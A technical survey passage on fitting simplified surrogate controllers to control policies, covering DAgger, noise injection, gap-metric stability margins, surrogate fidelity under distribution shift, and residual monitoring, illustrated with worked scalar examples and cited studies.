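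The ideal controller is unknown before the experiment, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose fitting a first model to open-loop data, designing a controller from it, and collecting the remaining data with that controller running. They prove that this beats a purely open-loop experiment if there are enough records. In simulations with 1,000 records, open-loop data gave 14 times the performance loss of data collected under the ideal controller, and 74 times with a weaker test signal. Much of this gap came from the larger input in closed loop, but an advantage of more than 50% remained when the inputs had equal variance. The two-stage experiment did almost as well as the ideal one, but when the first stage was too short, the first model was sometimes so poor that its controller destabilized the plant.

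Someone predicting an existing controller can avoid this problem because the original is already available to run. In the example, records from the original's loop best determine a − 0.9b, which is the loop factor under the original. If the plant model has to come from data, those records are a good source, provided they include a test signal.

### Fitting the loop's signals

Another approach is to fit the loop's behavior directly. Landau, Karimi and Constantinescu (2001), in *Direct Controller Order Reduction by Identification in Closed Loop*, simulate two loops with the same plant model Ĝ and the same random excitation. One loop contains the original K and the other the surrogate K̂. An algorithm adjusts the coefficients of K̂ to reduce the difference between the two loops' actions. Each controller receives measurements from its own loop, so the difference includes any drift that the surrogate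 causes.

In the sign convention used here, the objective is to minimize

‖K/(1 − KĜ) − K̂/(1 − K̂Ĝ)‖₂ = ‖(K − K̂)/((1 − KĜ)(1 − K̂Ĝ))‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is a root-mean-square size over all frequencies, unlike the peak gain. The two factors in the denominator are small at frequencies where the loops amplify signals, so controller errors there count most. This resembles the frequency weights used in controller reduction, except that one factor changes with K̂ during the fit. Engineers who care more about the plant's output than about the action can match the two outputs instead.

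In the falling-pole example, fitting the pole's lean gives a different surrogate from fitting the controller's actions. The original is again K = −1.5 − 6/(s + 10), and the surrogate is a constant. If both controllers receive the same random measurements, with equal power at all frequencies, the constant that best matches the actions is K̂ = −1.5, because the stored variable hardly responds to fast signals. If random shoves disturb both loops, the constant that best matches the lean is K̂ ≈ −2.10. The root-mean-square gap between the leans is then 4% of the original's lean, compared with 66% for K̂ = −1.5.

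The result depends on the quality of the plant model. Landau and Karimi, in *A Unified Approach to Model Estimation and Controller Reduction (Duality and Coherence)*, recommend fitting the plant model to the same loop signal that the reduced controller should preserve. They tested this on a simulated flexible transmission, simplifying both the plant model and the controller. The error in the loop's response to output disturbances was 0.132 with a plant model fitted this way and 0.208 with one fitted to a different signal. Using data from the full plant instead of the simulated original loop reduced the error to 0.110 with the matching model but raised it to 0.256 with the other.

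Landau, Airimitoaie and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of the Controller Complexity*, applied the method to a real vibration-damping system. They removed about 30% of the controller's 62 parameters with little loss in overall damping, but the largest amplification at any frequency rose to 7.5 decibels, above the specified limit of 6. Removing one more order from each part of the controller made the simulated loop unstable.

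The formulas hold only for linear controllers, but someone with a simulator can run a neural policy and its surrogate side by side in the same way. This objective is the closest to closed-loop fidelity of the fitting objectives discussed so far. It is also harder to optimize than action error, because changing one coefficient affects every later state.

### DAgger: asking the original about the surrogate's states

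DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, keeps the simple action error as its objective and changes the data. VIPER, which also weights states by the cost of a mistake, builds on it. Ross and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the original, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the original what it would have done in each of those states.
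4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the original can take some of the actions, which limits the time that a bad surrogate spends in irrelevant states.

In the earlier example, the copycat rule uₜ = 0.50uₜ₋₁ stands in for the original u = −0.7x on the plant x' = 1.2x + u. Suppose a run under the surrogate starts at x = 1 with an action of −0.7, and a gust then moves the next state from 0.5 to 0.6. The surrogate outputs −0.35, but the original would output −0.42. The following state is 0.37, where the surrogate outputs −0.175 and the original would output −0.259. Among all rules of the form uₜ = axₜ + buₜ₋₁, only the one with a = −0.7 and b = 0 fits both of the original's outputs. Without the gust, the surrogate would have repeated the original's run exactly, and DAgger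 would have gained no new information from it.

Ross and colleagues used a human's steering to train a linear controller for a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most laps were alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., imitators trained only on an expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get away from an obstacle.

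The guarantee applies to the states that the surrogate itself reaches. Let ε be the average loss of the best single surrogate of the chosen form on the states from all rounds. Suppose that the loss is strongly convex, as squared error with a penalty on large weights is, and that each round supplies unlimited runs. Then, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the run length T, at least one surrogate has an average loss of little more than ε on its own states. If this loss also bounds the rate of disagreement, the earlier bound uTε on the surrogate's extra cost applies, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. A very simple surrogate may have a large ε, which makes the guarantee weak.

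Even a small loss on the surrogate's own states doesn't guarantee that it predicts the original's behavior. Suppose the original is u = −0.68x for x up to 1 and u = 0 above 1. For readability, the surrogate's coefficient is rounded to one decimal place, giving u = −0.7x. Under a constant push of 0.49, starting from zero, the surrogate's state settles at 0.98 and its action error never exceeds 0.02. Refitting on these states would not change the rounded coefficient. But under the same push, the original's state passes 1 at the sixth step and then grows without limit. If the original's runs in the first round did not include this push, DAgger never finds the failure, though a single run of the original under the push would reveal it.

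The same procedure can improve a plant model. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) consider the common case where no available model is exactly right. With a single batch of data, their bound on the resulting controller's cost includes the largest ratio between how often that controller visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. If the controller spends 10% of its time where only 0.1% of the data lie, this ratio is at least 100. It is likely to be large in practice, because a controller optimized on the model tends to visit regions where the model underestimates cost. They instead draw half of each new batch from the current controller's runs and half from a fixed exploration scheme, so the bound no longer depends on that controller's ratio.

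### An air-hockey defender that loses sight of the puck

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) tested a DAgger-style correction on controllers with memory. A simulated robot arm uses a mallet to defend a goal against a single puck. The controller receives the arm's joint positions and velocities, the positions of the mallet and the puck, and a signal for whether the puck is visible, and it outputs a target position for the mallet 50 times a second. The puck is visible for the first 100 milliseconds, while the mallet stays still, and is then hidden for up to 400 milliseconds. A further test extends the hidden period to 500 milliseconds.

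The original is a DreamerV3 agent, which learns a model of its environment and carries a memory from step to step. Many shots come in pairs that look the same when the puck disappears but head for opposite sides of the goal, so only the earlier motion shows where to move. When Fan and Obst erased the original's memory at the start of a 400-millisecond blackout, its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%.

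The seven surrogates are small networks, so they are not readable, but their memories differ in a way that matters for analysis. Four have a memory of 64 numbers that is mostly or entirely linear. In the entirely linear version, each number shrinks by its own factor at every step and receives a weighted sum of new inputs. The other three add one, two or four nonlinear terms. A fifth surrogate uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard memory with nonlinear gates. The last two have no learned memory, though one receives the ten most recent puck observations.

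A pilot surrogate with two nonlinear terms, trained only on the original's runs, saved 67.1% of shots even when the puck stayed visible. After one round of correction, the same design saved 98.7%. This comparison covers only one design and one random seed, and the second fit also had more data. Fan and Obst report no test of adding the same number of the original's runs instead, though the racing experiment suggests that those would have helped much less.

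For the main study, they recorded 20,000 episodes of the original, with 713,257 steps in total. Each type of surrogate then played another 20,000 episodes, and the original labeled every step. Because the original has memory, it could not label isolated states. It had to follow each episode from the beginning, receiving the surrogate's observations and previous commands. Fan and Obst then trained five new networks of each type on the combined data and tested them on 225 new shots:

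| Controller | Saves with a 400 ms blackout |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% |
| Linear memory | 98.3% |
| Linear memory with 1, 2 or 4 nonlinear terms | 97.9%, 98.8%, 98.1% |
| GRU | 97.8% |
| Last ten puck observations | 86.0% |
| No memory | 44.4% |

The differences between the linear memory and the other learned memories are too small to distinguish from chance. The linear memory needs 2,304 weights and the GRU memory needs 19,200. Fan and Obst suggest that a linear memory may be enough because a hidden puck moves at nearly constant speed, and they expect nonlinear memory to matter when hidden objects can change their behavior. A linear memory also makes a surrogate easier to analyze. The bound for dropping stored variables applies to it if the previous commands are treated as another measured input.

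Matching save rates do not show that the surrogates predict the original's result on each shot. Every surrogate with a linear memory saved all the paired shots. On the 45 other shots, with a 500-millisecond blackout, the original saved 82.2%, the linear surrogate 71.1% and the GRU 73.8%. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few shots, but the overall averages clearly hide the cases where prediction is hardest.

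Fan and Obst then added random errors to the visible puck positions, with a standard deviation of 5 millimeters in each direction, and did not retrain any controller. On fresh shots with a 400-millisecond blackout, the results were:

| Controller | Exact positions | 5 mm errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Linear memory | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Linear memory with 4 nonlinear terms | 97.6% | 94.5% |
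| GRU | 96.8% | 92.9% |

The linear surrogate beat the GRU by 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 9.0. Neither surrogate accurately predicted the original's small drop in save rate. The GRU's save rate fell three times as far, and the linear surrogate's did not fall at all. The experiment does not explain why the linear memory was less sensitive to the errors. When there were errors but no blackout, the version with four nonlinear terms saved more of the 45 harder shots than the linear surrogate did.

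### Noise in the action, clean labels in the record

DAgger puts the surrogate in control, which may be unacceptable on real equipment. Zhang and colleagues show that one round of data collection with the original policy in control can be enough. They add random noise to the original's actions so that the state deviates from its usual path, and record how the original responds.

The plant receives the noisy action, but the record contains the action the original chose before noise was added. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.2x + u, the original is u = −0.7x, and the added noise is the only disturbance. Two different states with these clean labels are then enough to find −0.7 exactly. If the noisy actions are used as labels instead, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.87/√N, or 0.027 for 1,000 records. Stronger noise does not reduce this error, because it increases the error in the labels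 as much as it spreads out the states. In tests on Half Cheetah with strong noise, training on noisy labels gave very poor results, while training on clean labels improved performance.

Zhang and colleagues also keep some runs without noise. If every run is noisy and the original's response is curved, the surrogate fits an average of that curve over the scattered states and is slightly wrong on the normal path. Their theory uses half noisy and half clean runs. Let J be the expected sum, over a run, of the squared gaps in state and action between the surrogate's loop and the original's, with each step's contribution capped at 1. Let E be the surrogate's expected total squared action error on the mixed runs, and σ the size of the noise. Then

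J ≤ cTE/σ²,

where the constant c depends on how stable and smooth the system is. The result requires a stable original loop, a smooth plant, smooth controllers and noise below a certain size. Trees with constant leaves therefore fall outside it. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, it limits the gap between the two trajectories, which is what a prediction needs.

The noise enters the plant through the same channel as a surrogate's action errors, so it spreads the states most in the directions where those errors would grow most. It does not have to spread them equally in every direction. On Half Cheetah, this simple method did about as well as DAgger and DART, which shapes the noise to resemble the surrogate's errors. On a simulated humanoid, the iterative methods could do worse, partly because poor surrogates produced poor runs.

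The same paper tests action chunks on simulated robots. In a tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while merely predicting more actions ahead had little lasting effect. The robot's low-level controller keeps it close to the commanded position, which provides the stability that chunks need. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. On Half Cheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunks made performance much worse.

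### What each approach costs

| Approach | Queries to the original | Access to the plant | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | None | None | The records lack important states |
| Fitting loop signals | One per simulated step | A plant model | The model is wrong |
| Noise injection | One per recorded step | Runs of the original with noise | Noise disturbs a working system |
| DAgger | One for every state the surrogate visits | Repeated runs of the surrogate | A poor surrogate controls the plant |
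| Action chunks | None beyond the records | None for fitting | The plant is unstable without feedback |

Querying the original is laborious when it is a person, as in the racing game, but easy when it is a network. In the air-hockey study, each type of surrogate needed roughly 700,000 additional answers, assuming the surrogates' episodes were about as long as the original's, and a computer can supply these without supervision. For neural originals, the main drawback of DAgger is therefore having to run bad surrogates, and a simulator removes most of that drawback. An engineer with a simulator can run DAgger there and reserve the real plant for a few runs of the original with small added noise. The engineer can also use those runs to check whether the simulator responds to disturbances as the plant does.

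## Does the surrogate still predict when the environment changes?

The bound based on the surrogate's loop, dₜ < Lδ*/(1 − r̂), depends on the plant's response L to a difference in action, the contraction rate r̂ of the surrogate's loop, and the largest action error δ* on the original's recorded runs. A change in the environment can make any of these values out of date.

New starting states and new goals affect δ*. The plant still follows the same equations, but the original now passes through states missing from the log, where nobody has compared the two controllers. A new goal has a more lasting effect than a new start. Suppose the original steers the plant x' = 1.2x + u to a target g with u = −0.7x + 0.5g. If g was 0 in every recorded run, the surrogate u = −0.7x matches the log perfectly. With g = 1, the original settles at 1, while the surrogate's loop still settles at 0.

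The bounds rely on an unstated assumption that the measurements keep the same relation to the state and to each other, and new sensor errors can break it. Suppose a plant has two sensors that both report x. The original policy averages them, u = −0.35y₁ − 0.35y₂, and the surrogate reads only the first, u = −0.7y₁. The two policies agree in every recorded state. If the first sensor then sticks at zero, the original's control input is halved, which gives a loop factor of 0.85, so the state still shrinks. The surrogate's input is zero, so the state in its loop grows by 20% per step.

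New plant dynamics change L and r̂, and can do so without changing δ*. In practice, the three changes often occur together. For example, a car on ice responds differently to the steering wheel, so it soon slides at angles it never reached on a dry road.

### The same action error on a different plant

In the earlier example, the original controller u = −0.70x and its surrogate u = −0.65x had loop factors of 0.50 and 0.55 on the plant x' = 1.2x + u. If the plant changes to x' = 1.68x + u and the controllers stay the same, the loop factors rise to 0.98 and 1.03. The controllers' actions still differ by 0.05 per unit of state, but after 50 steps from a start at 1, the state is 0.36 under the original and 4.4 under the surrogate.

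The predictions get worse well before the surrogate gives the wrong verdict on stability, as a constant push of 1 on the state shows:

| Plant factor | Loop factors, original and surrogate | Original settles at | Surrogate settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.50 and 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.50 | 0.80 and 0.85 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 1.60 | 0.90 and 0.95 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.68 | 0.98 and 1.03 | 50 | grows without limit |
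| 1.75 | 1.05 and 1.10 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The two verdicts differ only for plant factors between 1.65 and 1.70. An engineer who tried both controllers at 1.50 and 1.75 would find the surrogate's verdict right both times and could easily conclude that it is also right in between.

### One margin for both errors

Plotting the action u against the measurement y shows why a harmless controller error became decisive. For constant signals, the original controller is the line u = −0.70y, and the old plant stays still only on the line u = −0.2y. If the two lines coincided, the loop could rest at any value of y, which is the edge of instability. The angle between them, arctan 0.70 − arctan 0.20 = 23.7°, is therefore a stability margin.

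The new plant's line is u = −0.68y, which is 22.9° from the old plant's line and only 0.8° from the original policy's. The surrogate's line is 2.0° from the original policy's, on the side of the plant's line. The surrogate therefore had a margin of 21.7° on the old plant, but its line is 1.2° past the new plant's.

*Gap metrics* extend this picture to signals that vary over time. The *graph* of a system replaces the line. It contains every pair of input and output signals with finite energy that the system allows. The gap d between two systems is the sine of the largest angle between their graphs, or, as Gu and Qiu (2014), in *Networked Robust Stabilization*, write it, the size of the difference between the projections onto the two graphs. The matching stability margin of a loop is

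b(G, K) = 1/‖M‖, where M is the matrix with rows [1, −K]/(1 − GK) and [G, −GK]/(1 − GK).

The entries of M are the loop's responses to disturbances at the plant's input and output, so a small b means that the loop amplifies some disturbance strongly. By definition b is 0 for an unstable loop, and it never exceeds 1. With one measurement and one action, both quantities reduce to a comparison at each frequency:

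b(G, K) = min |1 − GK| / √((1 + |G|²)(1 + |K|²))

d(G, G′) = max |G − G′| / √((1 + |G|²)(1 + |G′|²)).

The second formula gives the Vinnicombe gap, a variant that is never larger than the original gap. It holds if the two systems meet a condition on their unstable modes, and otherwise d is 1. The documentation page MathWorks' *gapmetric*, for a widely used engineering program, states the inequality that connects the two quantities, and it holds for both versions of the gap:

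arcsin b(G′, K′) ≥ arcsin b(G, K) − arcsin d(G, G′) − arcsin d(K, K′).

The change in the plant and the error in the controller both reduce the same stability margin. The stability condition behind this inequality comes from Qiu and Davison's *Feedback stability under simultaneous gap metric uncertainties in plant and controller* (1992). Gu and Qiu, who call it the arcsin theorem, state that a loop stays stable for every plant within a gap r_P and every controller within a gap r_C if and only if arcsin r_P + arcsin r_C is below arcsin b.

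In the scalar example, constant signals are the worst case throughout, so the formulas give the same angles as the drawing:

| Quantity | b or d | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Original's margin on the old plant | 0.402 | 23.7° |
| Change of the plant factor from 1.2 to 1.68 | 0.389 | 22.9° |
| Change of the controller from −0.70 to −0.65 | 0.034 | 2.0° |

The last two angles add up to 24.9°, more than the margin. To predict the original policy's stability, the calculation starts from the surrogate's margin on the old plant, 21.7°. If the plant factor rises only to 1.4, the plant change uses 10.5° of that margin and the controller error uses 2.0°, so the original policy must remain stable with at least 9.3° left. Its true margin on that plant is 13.2°.

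The guarantee is often this loose because the inequality assumes every change is in the worst direction. In a MathWorks example, a loop has a margin of 0.196 and the plant moves by a gap of 0.139. The inequality guarantees a remaining margin of 0.058 radians, but the actual margin is 0.100.

The gap also ranks plants differently from a comparison without feedback. In one MathWorks example, the plants 1/(s − 0.001) and 1/(s + 0.001) have a gap of only 0.0021, although the first is unstable and the second is stable, because any reasonable feedback overrides such slow drift. In another, the stable plants 50/(s + 50) and 50/(s + 50) × 8/(s + 8) have a gap of 0.61, although they settle to the same output under a constant input.

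Georgiou and Smith (1990) showed that plant and controller have interchangeable roles. If a controller stabilizes every plant within some gap of the nominal one, then every controller within the same gap of that controller stabilizes the nominal plant. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) showed that the closer two plants are, the less their closed-loop performance can differ under the same controller. Gu and Qiu also allow for faults in the communication link between plant and controller, such as a sensor signal that arrives with the wrong strength. Each link's distortion subtracts another arcsine term from the same margin.

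For linear systems, an engineer can sometimes calculate how much a simplification will reduce the margin. Breiten and colleagues describe a version of balanced truncation that guarantees a gap of at most 2Σσᵢ/√(1 + σᵢ²), where the σᵢ are the counterparts of the deleted Hankel singular values. Deleting a single value of 0.05 reduces the margin by at most 5.7°.

Gap metrics depend on the units of the signals. Recording the pushes in units ten times smaller lowers the original's b on the old plant from 0.40 to 0.10, although the loop is the same. The inequality then no longer guarantees that even the original keeps the loop stable after the change to 1.68. Engineers therefore weight the signals first, so that a disturbance of size 1 matters about equally in each. Like transfer functions, the metrics apply to a neural controller only near an operating point.

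### Simplified networks outside their data

Most evidence on how simplified networks behave under shift comes from networks that don't control anything. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to complete sequences of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the matching opening bracket, which it does by comparing internal vectors.

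The team simplified these vectors either by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most over 1,000 training sequences or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it deviated considerably from the original, which stayed almost perfect. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

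Both simplifications made the original look worse at handling new situations than it was. A third, which used no data and forced the network to look only at the single best-matching bracket, made the original look better than it was. This third simplification agreed with the original everywhere except on deep nesting, where it did slightly better.

Simplified versions of networks that completed Java code agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less often on Java with deeper nesting. The largest drop came from simplifying a component that copies words from earlier in the text. Agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

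Friedman and colleagues suggest that such simplifications keep the features that vary most in the sample, while the original also uses features that vary less there and matter only outside it. The two-plant example was an extreme case of this, because one coordinate never changed in the records. Friedman and colleagues' tests each scored single predictions, so errors could not compound as they do in a control loop.

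Later work has found the same mismatch in other settings. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict house prices in districts with middling incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network:

| Districts | Share of the network's variation that the surrogate explains | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 65% | 0.519 | 0.718 |
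| Lowest 10% | 29% | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 65% | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the poorest districts, the surrogate no longer matched the network's predictions. In the richest, it matched them as closely as before but predicted actual prices better than the network did. Its fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network itself was failing there.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found that new kinds of text rotate the directions the model mainly uses away from those the dictionary covers. They measured this rotation by the difference between two projections, much as the gap metric does for graphs, and proved that the extra activity the dictionary's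 main directions miss grows with the square of this distance. They needed only about 2,000 unlabeled samples of the model's activity to estimate the distance, so an engineer could look for such a shift without knowing the right answers.

A small distance was not enough, however. Lim and colleagues tested the dictionary on prompts designed to make the language model GPT-2 state falsehoods. They scored it by how much the model's output changed when they removed the 32 features the dictionary ranked as most important. The original dictionary scored 0.74 at a distance of 7.63. Rotating it to a distance of zero lowered the score to 0.44. Rotating it and then refitting its entries reduced the distance to 1.59 and raised the score to 0.96.

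In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the fidelity of simplified models among the field's open problems. They warn that a simplified model can contain mechanisms that the original lacks. Not finding a dangerous mechanism in the simplified model also doesn't show that the original lacks it.

For control, *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports a comparable result with simplified models of the plant. The researchers trained controllers entirely inside learned models, then moved them to a detailed simulator with sudden patches of ice. The learned model with the lowest prediction error produced the best controller when tested inside learned models, but that ranking did not hold in the detailed simulator. Telling the controller which surface it was on did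 not necessarily help, because the controller could learn to rely on the learned model's errors for that surface.

### Surrogates that are more robust than the original, or less

*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) comes closest to studying readable control surrogates under shift. Eleven simulated vehicles shared a track with junctions and followed the same policy, which chose among five levels of acceleration. The study used five track layouts. The team fitted decision trees to the recorded behavior, using up to 308 candidate measurements such as the distance to the next junction.

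Trees fitted to records from all five layouts matched more than 90% of actions even after heavy pruning. Trees fitted only to the largest layout also did well on the others, but those fitted only to the smallest did poorly elsewhere at matching actions and avoiding collisions and traffic jams. Bewley and colleagues conclude that the small layout produced too few different arrangements of vehicles. The vehicles obeyed the same laws of motion on every track, so the shift was mainly in the states they encountered, and fitting trees to more varied records dealt with it. Both policies were hand-written rules, one of them itself a tree with 39 leaves, so a neural network policy may be harder for a tree to imitate.

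Medium-sized trees also crashed or stalled less often than the largest ones, possibly because they changed acceleration less often. Simplicity can thus give a surrogate robustness that it didn't get from the original policy, which improves its driving but makes it a misleading predictor of how that policy will behave.

Car racing provides a more dramatic case. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural drivers in a racing simulator and searched for short programs that imitate them. They trained on one track at a time and tested on others. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, later retrained the networks with half the reward for forward speed:

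| Track | Program, lap time | Original networks | Cautious networks, lap time and share that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48, 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54, 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13, 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46, 100% |

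The programs finished all four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks they imitated crashed on every one, so using a program to predict whether its network would finish would have given the wrong answer each time. There was already a warning on the training tracks, where the programs drove more slowly than the networks, and much more slowly on Aalborg.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that this lower speed, rather than the readable form, explains much of the programs' success, since most of the cautious networks also finished. The last column is weak evidence for Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen because only four of the 15 cautious networks trained on Aalborg learned to complete that track.

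Robustness also depends on the choice of inputs. In two grid-world tasks that Rajabpour and colleagues examined, a network that received the entire grid scored perfectly on small grids and zero on grids of 100 by 100. A simpler network that received only a few observations and its own last action scored perfectly on both. A surrogate that drops inputs for readability can gain robustness in the same way. Verma and colleagues' program for acceleration uses two of the car's 29 sensors, so faults in the other 27 cannot affect it directly, even if they affect the network.

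A surrogate can succeed under shift without predicting the original's behavior, as the scalar plant shows. The surrogate u = −0.75x is off by as much as u = −0.65x, but in the other direction. On a plant with a factor of 1.72, the original's loop factor is 1.02 and this surrogate's is 0.97. After 50 steps from 1, the state is 2.7 under the original and 0.2 under the surrogate. This surrogate therefore succeeds where the original fails, the reverse of what happens with u = −0.65x. Under noisy puck positions, the air-hockey surrogates also deviated from their original in both directions. A test under shift shows how well a surrogate predicts the original only if it runs both controllers under the same shift and compares them case by case.

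### Controllers that adapt to the plant

All these comparisons treat the original as a fixed rule. Human pilots are not fixed rules, as the engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues found in the 1950s and 1960s. In their experiments, people used a stick to keep a moving marker on target while the researchers varied how the marker responded to the stick. The pilots changed their behavior so that pilot and plant together stayed nearly the same. McRuer's *crossover model* describes the combination as

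−GK ≈ ω e^(−τs)/s

near the frequency at which a signal returns from a trip around the loop with its original size. Here ω is that frequency, and τ is the pilot's delay. The minus sign comes from the convention u = Ky.

| What the stick sets | Plant G | What the pilot responds to |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's position | 1 | The error accumulated over time |
| The marker's speed | 1/s | The current error |
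| The marker's acceleration | 1/s² | Mainly how fast the error is changing |

Suppose we fit a surrogate to records from the second plant, with ω = 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds. The surrogate applies a push of −3 times the error after the delay, and this simple rule may fit very well. On the third plant, the same rule produces an oscillation that doubles in size about every 2.5 seconds. A trained pilot keeps control of the third plant by switching to a different rule, so the surrogate describes the pilot accurately only on the second plant.

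A neural controller with memory can behave the same way if it was trained on many versions of a plant, because its memory can store how the plant responded to recent actions. For example, a controller might estimate the plant factor a and output u = −(a − 0.5)x. On the plant with a = 1.2, once the estimate has settled, it is indistinguishable from the surrogate u = −0.7x. On the plant with a = 1.68, it becomes u = −1.18x and still halves the state at every step, whereas the surrogate predicts that the state shrinks by only 2% per step. In the drawing, the controller's line rotates by 14.7°, so its distance from the plant's line stays the same.

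To predict behavior on a new plant, the surrogate has to be fitted to records from several plants, and it needs either some memory or the plant's parameters as an input. More records from the first plant, or a closer fit to them, can't replace these. For pilots, the crossover model is a good surrogate of this kind. It is simple because it describes the behavior of the whole loop, which stays constant across plants.

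### Watching the residual during operation

An operator can check the surrogate continuously while the original policy controls the plant. At every step, both receive the same measurements, and a monitor compares their actions. This requires no plant model.

The residual rises when the original enters states where the surrogate is inaccurate. It also rises when a sensor fault affects the controllers differently. With the stuck sensor described earlier, it jumps from zero to 0.35 per unit of state. Adaptation raises it too, and the adaptive controller's residual on the new plant is 0.48 per unit of state. An alarm in this last case correctly indicates that the surrogate no longer describes the controller, even though the controller is working as intended.

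A monitor of this kind can miss a change in the plant. When the plant factor rises from 1.2 to 1.68, the state under u = −0.70x still shrinks, by 2% per step. The residual shrinks with it, from 0.050 to 0.018 over 50 steps, even though the state would have reached 4.4 under the surrogate's control. The monitor can detect the change if it also predicts the next state as 1.2x + u, because that prediction is off by 0.48x after one step.

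Both checks can miss an error that all the components share. If the only sensor reads 0.1 too high, the original holds the true state at −0.14 instead of 0. Both controllers then receive a reading of −0.04, where their actions differ by only 0.002.

The alarm limit also depends on the plant. Earlier, the surrogate u = −0.7x kept the state between −1 and 1 on the old plant as long as the residual stayed below 0.5. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.2 for a plant factor of 1.5 and 0.02 for 1.68. At 1.68, an operator who kept the old limit would accept residuals up to 25 times too large.

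Even a working alarm can sound too late. If the plant factor rises to 1.75, the state grows by 5% per step under the original policy. If the motor's strongest push is 0.7, full force can bring the state back only when 0.75x is less than 0.7, that is, when x is below 0.93. With the surrogate u = −0.65x and an alarm limit of 0.05, the largest residual in the old log, a state that starts at 0.1 passes 0.93 at step 46, and the alarm sounds at step 48.

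A more sensitive alarm adds limited warning time because the state grows exponentially. Halving the alarm's limit gives the warning about 14 steps earlier if the state grows by 5% per step, but less than two steps earlier if it grows by 50%. Greater sensitivity also causes more false alarms.

The two plants that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed are the worst case for any monitor. Each original controller stabilizes its own plant and destabilizes the other. If plant 1 turned into plant 2 during operation while the coordinate p was zero, no measurement would change. After a displacement of 0.001, p would more than double at every step and exceed 1 at the ninth. A surrogate that copied the original controller perfectly would show zero residual throughout. Checking the predicted next state against the measured one would reveal the new plant one step after the displacement. A deliberate test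 push could displace p earlier, but it would also start the growth.
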